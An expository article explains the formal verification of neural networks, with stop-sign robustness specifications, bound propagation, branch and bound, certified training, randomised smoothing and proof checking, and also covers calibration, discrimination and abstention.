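# Formal verification and calibrated uncertainty as ways to make AI behaviour predictable

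## What formal verification and calibrated uncertainty are

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set. Engineers used it on computer chips and conventional software long before they tried it on machine learning. A system has calibrated uncertainty when the probabilities it attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right, so that about 80% of answers given 80% confidence are correct. Both make an AI system more predictable. A proof establishes in advance how the system behaves over a whole range of inputs. Reliable confidence figures show which individual answers may be wrong, so low confidence can trigger a refusal, a fallback or a human check.

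### Neural networks and the limits of testing

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that takes one list of numbers and returns another. In a car's camera system, the input might be the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph, and the output might be a score for each kind of road sign. The system then reports the sign with the highest score.

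The network computes its output by repeating two operations. It forms weighted sums of the numbers it has so far, adding a constant to each, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every sum. Work on verification usually uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Training adjusts the weights and constants, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. An inspector can't read the network's rule for recognising a stop sign, for example, because nobody writes one down.

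Developers therefore test the network on examples they kept out of the training data and count the correct answers. This gives a fair estimate of how the network will do on similar examples, but it leaves every untested input open. A toy network with a single input between 0 and 1 shows why:

f(x) = 0.005 − ReLU(x − 0.50) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.51) − ReLU(x − 0.52)

Suppose a positive output means "safe". A tester who tries x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets 0.005 every time, but at x = 0.51 the output is −0.005. The faulty stretch is only a hundredth wide, and all eleven tests miss it.

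With one input, a finer grid of tests would soon find the fault, but images have too many inputs for that. A colour picture of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 input values. If each may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, a single photograph has 3 to the power 2,700 variants, a number with 1,289 digits. In a well-known paper, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the label that even very accurate networks gave an image. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces interest in the problem to that paper.

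### Specifications, verifiers and counterexamples

Verification begins with a specification, an exact statement of what someone wants to prove. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard form, which pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. The verification problem is to decide whether every input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second.

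Take a photograph of a stop sign that the network labels correctly, and call it x*. The input condition allows any image x in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, say 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The output condition requires the score for "stop sign" to stay at least as high as the score for any other label:

for every x with |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i, f_stop(x) ≥ f_k(x) for every other label k.

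No small change to the pixels of the stop sign photograph may change its label. This property is called local robustness. It is "local" because it covers only images close to that photograph.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network meets a specification. It returns one of three results: proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these as 1, −1 and 0. A counterexample is an input inside the specified set for which the property fails. In this case, it would be a slightly altered photograph that the network labels as, for instance, a speed limit. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A "proved" result is harder to check from outside because it covers more inputs than anyone could run. Verifiers reach it by working out limits on the network's outputs over the entire set at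 once.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "inconclusive" is sound but useless, and one that always answers "true" is complete but dangerous, because it also approves properties that are false. Szász and colleagues note that a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is also complete but not sound. SobolBox, an entrant in the annual competition for neural network verifiers, works roughly this way. It runs the network on well-spread sample points and searches around the most extreme outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the competition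 report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes SobolBox's verdict that no counterexample exists as "high-confidence but unsound", which is also true of testing in general.

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara asked the stop-sign question of three real traffic-sign classifiers, which had scored between about 82% and 96% on German road signs. For each network they picked three photographs at random and five values of ε, from 1 to 15, giving 45 specifications. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifier found counterexamples to 36 of them and that no verifier proved any. The networks are unusual, built largely from weights of +1 and −1, and the verifiers had at most eight minutes per specification, so the result is a poor guide to the networks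 in actual cars. It does show that accuracy implies little about robustness. Even if all nine undecided specifications belonged to the most accurate network, six of its fifteen would still have failed.

Local robustness is a weak property, since a network that labelled every image "stop sign" would satisfy it perfectly. An engineer would like to prove that every picture of a stop sign gets the right label, but nobody knows how to write "picture of a stop sign" as a condition on pixel values. Cordeiro and colleagues make the more general point that the inputs a network will receive in use have no precise mathematical definition, so specifications usually cover small regions around known examples instead.

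Specifications can express more when the inputs have a physical meaning. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that use five measurements, such as the distance and relative speed of an intruding aircraft, to advise a plane on how to avoid a collision. One of its specifications, which an aviation engineer could recognise as important, is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

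A proof covers only the inputs its specification describes. Fog, low sun and graffiti change many pixels by far more than a few steps. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) examines stop-sign detection in a driving simulator with the sign's contrast, texture and colour altered and, in one case, with dense fog and the sun ten degrees above the horizon. A proof of local robustness with ε = 3 would still be true, but it would not cover the detector's behaviour in that fog.

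### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Most classifiers estimate their confidence in an answer by converting their scores into positive numbers that add up to one and taking the largest. This calculation works for any image, foggy or clear, but that doesn't mean the resulting number is reliable.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the predicted events happen. The idea comes from the study of forecasting, and Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain it with the example of weather. It rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. People can act on a calibrated forecast without adjusting it. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one counts as a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain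 would take the umbrella whenever it was 10% or more. Someone with only a calibrated forecast can do no better than follow the same rule.

A system can be perfectly calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a system might answer 1,000 questions, get 700 right, and state 70% confidence every time. Its confidence matches its base rate, the overall share of right answers, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it states the same confidence for the 300 wrong answers as for the 700 right ones.

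Suppose another system also gets 700 answers right. It states 90% confidence on 750 of its answers, of which 675 are right, and 10% on the other 250, of which 25 are right. This system is perfectly calibrated too, but a user who discards its low-confidence answers keeps 750 with an error rate of 10%, compared with 30% for the full set. A user can't lower the base-rate forecaster's error rate this way, because it states 70% on every answer and any cut-off would keep either all of them or none.

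The two systems differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. A system can also discriminate well without being calibrated. In an example adapted from *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), a system might state 51% confidence in every right answer and 49% in every wrong one. This separates the answers perfectly, but the confidence values are badly calibrated because the answers given 51% are always right.

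Reports of model performance often omit either discrimination or calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review of medical prediction models in which 63% were reported with a measure of discrimination and 36% with a measure of calibration. A calibration figure alone can also mislead. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on earlier measures, a forecaster who always states the base rate scores as well as or better than one who honestly reports informed probabilities. This is partly because, by chance, many small groups of answers stray further from their expected frequencies than one large group does. Without a measure of discrimination, a low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a system's stated probabilities distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes.

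The main practical use of confidence is abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person or another system. The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and accepts only answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) traces this method through several decades of research. Other methods train the model to abstain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. The input may be ambiguous, like a half-hidden sign that could be either of two kinds, so that a mistake is likely. Or it may be novel, meaning very unlike anything in the training data. A system that handles ambiguity well can still handle novelty badly. For example, it may give a sign from a foreign country a high score for the wrong label.

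Novelty is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a model and the data it meets in use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) splits a German collection of traffic sign images into those taken by day and those taken at night, and tests classifiers on the change in brightness. With only ten kinds of sign to choose from, ordinary classifiers got about half of the test images right. If such a classifier had been right 95% of the time when it stated 95% confidence on images like its training data, that record would be no reason to believe the same figure after the lighting changed.

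Even with no shift, calibration holds only on average over a population. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but badly miscalibrated for those with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure. A doctor would be wrong to trust it for those patients. A confidence estimate is available for every input, including the foggy photograph, but it supports only a claim about averages, and only while new cases resemble the old ones. The proof about the stop sign covers a small set of images, but it holds for every image in that set and needs no assumption about which images are common.

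### What exactly has been verified

People use the phrase "verified AI" for proofs about three different things: the network itself, the software around it, and what it produces.

The stop-sign proof treats the network as a mathematical function that computes with exact numbers. Real computers round, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. Szász and colleagues point out that in a common number format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. They built networks whose behaviour changes with such details of the machine, and every verifier they tried was vulnerable to this trick.

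In a car, other software crops the photograph, passes the numbers to the network and turns the label into a command to the brakes. Engineers can use established methods to prove things about this software, such as that the brakes engage within half a second whenever the network reports a stop sign. That proof holds however the network works inside, but it doesn't show whether the network reports the right sign. To prove that the car stops at stop signs, engineers have to combine a proof about the software, stated in metres and seconds, with a proof about the network, stated in lists of scaled numbers. *Vehicle* (2024) calls the lack of a practical method for this the embedding gap. It also reports that the largest network verified by then entirely inside an interactive theorem prover (a program in which a person and a computer build a proof together) had a few hundred neurons.

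The remaining approach is to ignore how the network works and check each output. If a network proposes a path for the car, a small conventional program can check that the path ends before the stop line and touches no obstacle on the map. If a network writes a mathematical proof, a proof checker can verify each step. This works however large or opaque the network is, but only if somebody can write a specification for the output. The label "stop sign" has no such specification because, as noted earlier, there is no formula for which images show a stop sign.

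Each kind of proof also has a trusted base, which is everything that must be assumed correct for the proven result to hold in practice. This usually includes the specification, the model of the hardware and the proof checker. For the path planner, it also includes the map.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well these methods work. Theorems are certain given their assumptions, and a few set limits that no engineering can remove, but they cannot show that the assumptions hold in a particular car or clinic. Competitions show what verifiers can do on fixed problems within a time limit, and they also reveal errors when the organisers know the answers beforehand. Experiments on classifiers and language models measure calibration and discrimination directly, but only for particular models and questions, and the models change quickly. Records from aircraft, robots, vehicles and hospitals come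 closest to practice, but it is hard to tell how much of a good record is due to the proof or the confidence estimate. Anyone can rerun the check on a machine-checked software proof, so the main doubt is whether the specification matches what people wanted. The proposal to base the safety of advanced AI on proof concerns systems that do not yet exist, so the case for and against it rests mostly on argument.

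## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

A verifier has to settle a claim about infinitely many inputs with a finite amount of arithmetic. A network small enough to work through by hand shows the main ways of doing this. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer might want to prove that y never exceeds 3, or the stronger claim that y never exceeds 2.5. Both claims are true, but some methods can prove only the first, and the crudest can prove neither.

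### One output, three bounds

Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. The sum of two numbers between −1 and 1 lies between −2 and 2, and so does their difference, so z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2. ReLU turns that range into 0 to 2. Adding two such numbers gives a value between 0 and 4. The resulting bound, y ≤ 4, is correct but proves neither claim. For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2. But h₁ is 2 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and then h₂ is 0. Interval arithmetic can't rule this case out because it doesn't track that both ReLUs depend on the same inputs.

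Linear bounds do record it. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, which is 0.5z + 1. Putting that line in place of each ReLU gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. This proves y ≤ 3 but leaves y ≤ 2.5 open.

The third method splits each ReLU into two cases. A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive and "off" when its input is negative. Within each case the network is linear:

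- With both on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- With only the first on, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- With only the second on, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- With both off, y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2, for instance, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Splitting proves both claims and would also disprove a false one such as y ≤ 1.9. But the number of cases can double with every extra ReLU. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

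### Exact encodings

One family of verifiers uses a constraint solver for the case analysis. The verifier writes the network and the negation of the property as constraints, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any such values give a counterexample, and if none exist, the property holds.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual encoding. Every weighted sum becomes a linear equation, and the input ranges and the forbidden output become inequalities. The solver sets the ReLU conditions aside at first, apart from simple consequences such as h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. This leaves a linear programme, a system of linear conditions that fast algorithms can solve. To test y ≤ 2.5, the solver looks for a solution with y ≥ 2.5. It might return x₁ = x₂ = 0 with h₁ = h₂ = 1.25. These numbers satisfy all the linear conditions,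 but ReLU(0) is 0, not 1.25, so they don't describe a real run of the network. The solver then picks a ReLU and splits the problem in two. One half adds z ≥ 0 and h = z, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and h = 0. It keeps splitting until it finds a real counterexample or every branch is impossible.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made this practical for networks with a few hundred neurons. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programmes. When the values assigned to a ReLU's input and output do not match, Reluplex changes one of them, and it splits the ReLU into cases only if these repairs keep failing. Its successor, Marabou, uses the same approach but first computes bounds in several ways, so that many ReLUs never need a split.

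The other common encoding uses mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a switch d that is either 0 or 1. For an input between −2 and 2, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2d, h ≤ z + 2(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0. A solver usually begins by letting d take fractional values. The last two conditions then limit h to 0.5z + 1, the same line as in the worked example. The solver therefore starts with the bound y ≤ 3 and lowers it towards 2 as it fixes the switches at 0 or 1.

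Exact methods are complete but often run out of time on large networks. They are still useful on small ones, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, includes a mixed-integer mode for smaller networks. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) used the mixed-integer encoding to test verifiers in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They created hard problems with known answers by computing exactly how far an input can move before its label changes, then setting ε just below that distance.

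### Linear bounds for a whole network

Abstract interpretation is an older technique from software analysis. It replaces the exact set of values a program can reach, which is usually too complicated to write down, with a simpler set that is sure to contain it. Intervals are the simplest choice. CROWN and DeepPoly, which are essentially the same method, bound each neuron's value between two linear functions.

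LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the steps. The verifier first runs interval arithmetic forward through the network to get a range, from ℓ to u, for the input of every ReLU. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is stable. It behaves as a linear function throughout, so the verifier needs no approximation. If the range contains zero, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

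αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1.

Next it works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the ReLU has a positive weight and the lower line where the weight is negative. When it reaches the inputs, it has a single linear function, which is x₁ + 2 in the example. It can easily find the maximum of this function over the input box by setting each input to one end of its range. The procedure is mostly matrix multiplication, so it runs very fast on graphics processors (GPUs).

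The upper line is fixed, but the slope α of the lower line is free, and a good choice depends on the property. Take a lower bound on y in the example. With the same slope for both ReLUs,

y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

A slope of 1 gives y ≥ −2, while a slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. A version called α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It computes how the bound would change if each slope changed slightly, moves all the slopes in the direction that improves the bound, and repeats. It can stop at any time and still be sound, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound.

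Better slopes don't help prove y ≤ 2.5, because that calculation uses only the upper lines. No method that encloses the two ReLUs separately can prove an upper bound below 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 each upper line allows its ReLU to reach 1.5, although the true value is 1. Troxell and colleagues built networks that exploit this weakness. One of their designs subtracts one ReLU from another that has the same input plus a larger constant, as in ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s). The difference is never negative, but if s ranges from −2 to 2 and the verifier treats the two ReLUs separately, the best linear lower bound it can get is −0.5.

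An inequality about several neurons at once can avoid the problem. In the worked example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is true and immediately proves the property. Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, look for them only among a few neurons that seem to cause the most slack. With this addition, Marabou solved 49% more robustness problems on networks that read handwritten digits. The networks were small and fully connected, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to larger designs.

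### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine cheap bounds with splitting. They compute a bound, and only if it fails to prove the property do they split the problem and bound each part again. In the example, the first bound on y is 3, which doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier splits the first ReLU. If it is off, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, and that branch is finished. If it is on, the bound is

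y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3,

so the verifier splits the second ReLU as well, and both of the resulting cases give at most 2. It has examined three final cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but in a network with thousands of ReLUs, closing one branch early can remove an enormous number of cases below it.

Each split also tells the verifier something about the inputs, and plain linear bounds can't use that information. With both ReLUs on, y = 2x₁. Over the whole square of inputs, 2x₁ can be as low as −2, but y can't be negative. The missing facts are the split constraints, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a cheap way to include them. They subtract a multiple of each constrained quantity from the output:

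y − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂), with β₁ and β₂ at least 0.

In this branch the verifier subtracts numbers that are never negative, so the result can't exceed y, and any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on y. If both multipliers are 0, the bound is −2 as before. If both are 1, everything cancels and the bound is 0, which is exact. The verifier tunes these multipliers by gradient ascent together with the slopes α, and the two sets of parameters give α,β-CROWN its name. If a combination of splits is contradictory, no input satisfies it, and the verifier can raise the bound without limit by adjusting the multipliers, then discard the branch. Wang and colleagues use this in their proof that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete.

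The practical gain comes from examining each branch faster. On 100 properties of a small image classifier, Wang and colleagues compared their method, β-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound verifier that solved a linear programme for each branch. The older verifier examined about 1,000 branches per property, took 39 minutes on average and hit the one-hour limit on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 branches per property, took two minutes on average and hit the limit on 3%. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the current tool can process tens of thousands of branches at once on a single GPU.

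Branching can also matter far more than the quality of the first bound. For one digit classifier, linear bounds alone verified 1% of 200 test images and took a tenth of a second per image, while β-CROWN with branching verified 70.5% and took about 21 seconds per image. No verifier could have verified more than 76.5%, because the classifier got the remaining images wrong or had known counterexamples near them.

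A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, which works well when there are only a few inputs. In both forms, a bound that fails to prove the property everywhere may still prove it for some of the inputs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, exploit this. The first linear bound in the example, y ≤ x₁ + 2, already proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. The verifier can cut that part away and keep only the strip where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1. On the strip, z₁ and z₂ range from −0.5 to 2, so the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

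y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the second claim without any splitting.

In the example the remaining region is a box, but the cut is usually diagonal, and Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that still contains the whole region, using a short formula to calculate the new limits for each input. Complete clipping keeps the diagonal cut and uses it to tighten the range of individual neurons inside the network. With one cut, the verifier finds the best value of a single multiplier by sorting a list of candidates. With several cuts, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In their comparison, this was about 880 times faster than a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten steps, with similar accuracy.

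Reducing the number of subproblems doesn't always reduce the total time. On a set of problems about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but cut the total time only from 115 seconds to 84. On networks used inside databases and other computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time, while relaxed clipping cut the time by about a quarter. Complete clipping helped most on the hardest problems. For one controller of a simulated drone, α,β-CROWN didn't finish in three days without clipping, but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping.

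### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also make verification easier by changing the network. If the two ReLUs in the example had an extra constant of 2, as in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), their inputs would never be negative and both would be stable. Linear bounds would then be exact, and the verifier would not need to split. But the network would compute 2x₁ + 4, a straight line without the bends that let a network fit complicated data.

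Certified training applies the same pressure more gradually. Ordinary training raises the score of the right label on each training image. In the simplest form of certified training, the program defines a box of small changes around the image and uses interval arithmetic to calculate the lowest possible score for the right label and the highest possible score for each other label. It then adjusts the weights to improve that worst case. Networks trained this way have tighter intervals, but the calculated worst case overstates the real one, especially early in training, and training against it tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. Newer methods lessen this problem by combining the interval calculation with training on the most damaging altered images a search can find.

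Ladner and colleagues give results for six classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with one of these mixed methods. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that the label stays the same throughout the box. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network trained for changes of up to 2 steps in 255 had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary training routinely gives more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though often with larger networks, so certified training may not account for the whole difference. The 2-step and 8-step networks share the same design, so network size does not explain the large drop between them.

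A wider version of the 2-step network had a slightly higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. This doesn't show that it was less robust, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one, even with 1,000 seconds per image. If most of the unfinished cases were robust, the wider network would be more robust overall. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and verifiers can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify.

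### Randomised smoothing

All the methods so far track values through every layer, so they become slow or imprecise as networks grow. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, runs the original network on them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large majority remains the most common.

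Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how far the image can move. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and let pB be an upper bound for the runner-up. The winner stays the same for every image within a distance R of the original, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

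Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Moving the image by a distance δ changes a label's position on this scale by at most δ/σ. The winner therefore drops no lower than Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ, and the runner-up rises no higher than Φ⁻¹(pB) + δ/σ, so the winner stays ahead as long as δ is less than R.

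With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker could use all of it on one pixel value or spread it evenly over the 2,700 values of a 30-by-30 colour photograph, which would change each by about 2.9 steps in 255. The guarantee would therefore cover the stop-sign specification from the previous section for ε = 2, but not quite for ε = 3.

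The formula is a theorem, but nobody can compute pA exactly, because that would mean labelling every possible noisy copy. The user has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose 100 noisy copies all get the label "stop sign". The user can then conclude, at 99.9% confidence, only that pA is at least 0.933. Taking pB to be the remaining 0.067, the radius is about 0.375. If 100,000 copies all got that label, the radius would be about 0.95. At this confidence level, the estimate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being too high, in which case the certificate may be false. The user can make this risk as small as they like, though never zero, by choosing a higher confidence level. The risk doesn't depend on whether the image resembles the training data.

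The method does not use the network's internal structure, so it works on networks far too large for the others. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a car would have to run the network many times for each answer. The network must also recognise noisy images. More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail, so accuracy falls here too. Ladner and colleagues describe two conventional verifiers, NNV and its successor n2v, that can now switch to a sampling method with a probabilistic guarantee when a network is too large for their exact methods.

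### Proofs that a separate program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but verifiers normally give no evidence for a "proved" verdict. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers can exceed 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have repeatedly found soundness bugs in them. Troxell and colleagues' test problems exposed another bug and several issues with numerical tolerances. Even a verifier without bugs usually rounds its numbers, so its guarantee holds only up to rounding errors, as LeCates and Wu acknowledge of their own tool.

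Proving a verifier correct line by line is rarely feasible, so it is more practical to have the verifier write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such a method for Marabou. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the verifier's search. Each fork splits one ReLU into its on and off cases, and each leaf holds a short list of multipliers showing that its case is impossible.

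In the example, the verifier has to rule out y ≥ 2.5. At the end point where both ReLUs are on, three equations hold: y = h₁ + h₂, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The verifier records a multiplier of 1 for each. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives y − 2x₁ = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and x₁ is at most 1, so y − 2x₁ must be at least 0.5, and this case is impossible. The Farkas lemma (1902) guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions is impossible. The checker confirms that every fork covers both cases and does the arithmetic at each end point, without having to search for anything. If the numbers don't work out, for example because of a rounding error in the verifier, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

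These proofs can be very large, partly because the verifier records every intermediate fact it derives, including those the proof doesn't need. Isac and colleagues trace which facts each final contradiction depends on and delete the rest. Their best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a different method. A verifier would merge neurons with similar ranges to get a smaller network, prove the property there, and then prove separately that the small network's possible outputs include all those of the original. They have published the framework but no measurements. They also note that verifiers have to switch off some optimisations while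 producing proofs, which slows them down.

The checker itself must then be trusted. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, so it shares some of the weaknesses it is meant to catch. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and its developers can prove properties of the checker itself. Exact arithmetic is slower, so the design includes several checking modes that trade reliability against scale. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that likewise accepts a certificate only if its equations and inequalities hold exactly when calculated with fractions. Even then, the proof does not cover rounding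 in the deployed network.

Independent checking matters more as AI systems begin to write the verifiers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to produce Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. A checkable proof would let a user rely on such a tool's verdict without trusting its code. The competition doesn't yet require proofs for "proved" verdicts, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

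## Theorems on what verification cannot do

Faster computers and better verifiers will ease some of the difficulties described so far, but others follow from theorems. Each theorem holds only under its assumptions, so a limit on verifying every possible program, for example, need not apply to a particular network in a car.

### Why verification can take so long

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

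Katz and colleagues gave the first proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in that proof. They also showed that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with one layer of ReLUs and a single output. Their method turns instances of 3SAT into networks. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the letters in a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", makes every clause true. It was one of the first problems proved NP-complete.

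Each letter becomes an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For each letter, the network adds

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½),

which is the distance between x and ½. It reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. For each clause, the network subtracts a penalty. The penalty for "A or B or not C" is

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

This is 1 when A and B are false and C is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven combinations. With n letters, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. If an engineer asks a verifier to prove that the output always stays below n/2, any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof would show that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard even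 if all the weights and constants come from just three values, namely zero, one positive number and one negative number.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed checking a counterexample by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange objected that the counterexample's numbers might have too many digits to write down, and used the on-or-off state of each ReLU as the evidence instead. Fixing those states reduces the problem to a linear programme, and any linear programme that has a solution has one of manageable length. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs. If there are only a few, a verifier can try every combination of states, however many inputs the network has.

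NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran an exact verifier for up to an hour per image on two digit classifiers, each with two layers of 100 neurons. They measured robust error, the share of test images that a classifier either gets wrong or could get wrong after a small change. The first classifier was trained on images altered by an attack program, and the verifier could only narrow its robust error to between 16.25% and 34.37%. The second used certified training, and the verifier settled every image, giving a robust error of exactly 14.45%. The second classifier's ordinary error was slightly higher, at 4.09% compared with 3.33%.

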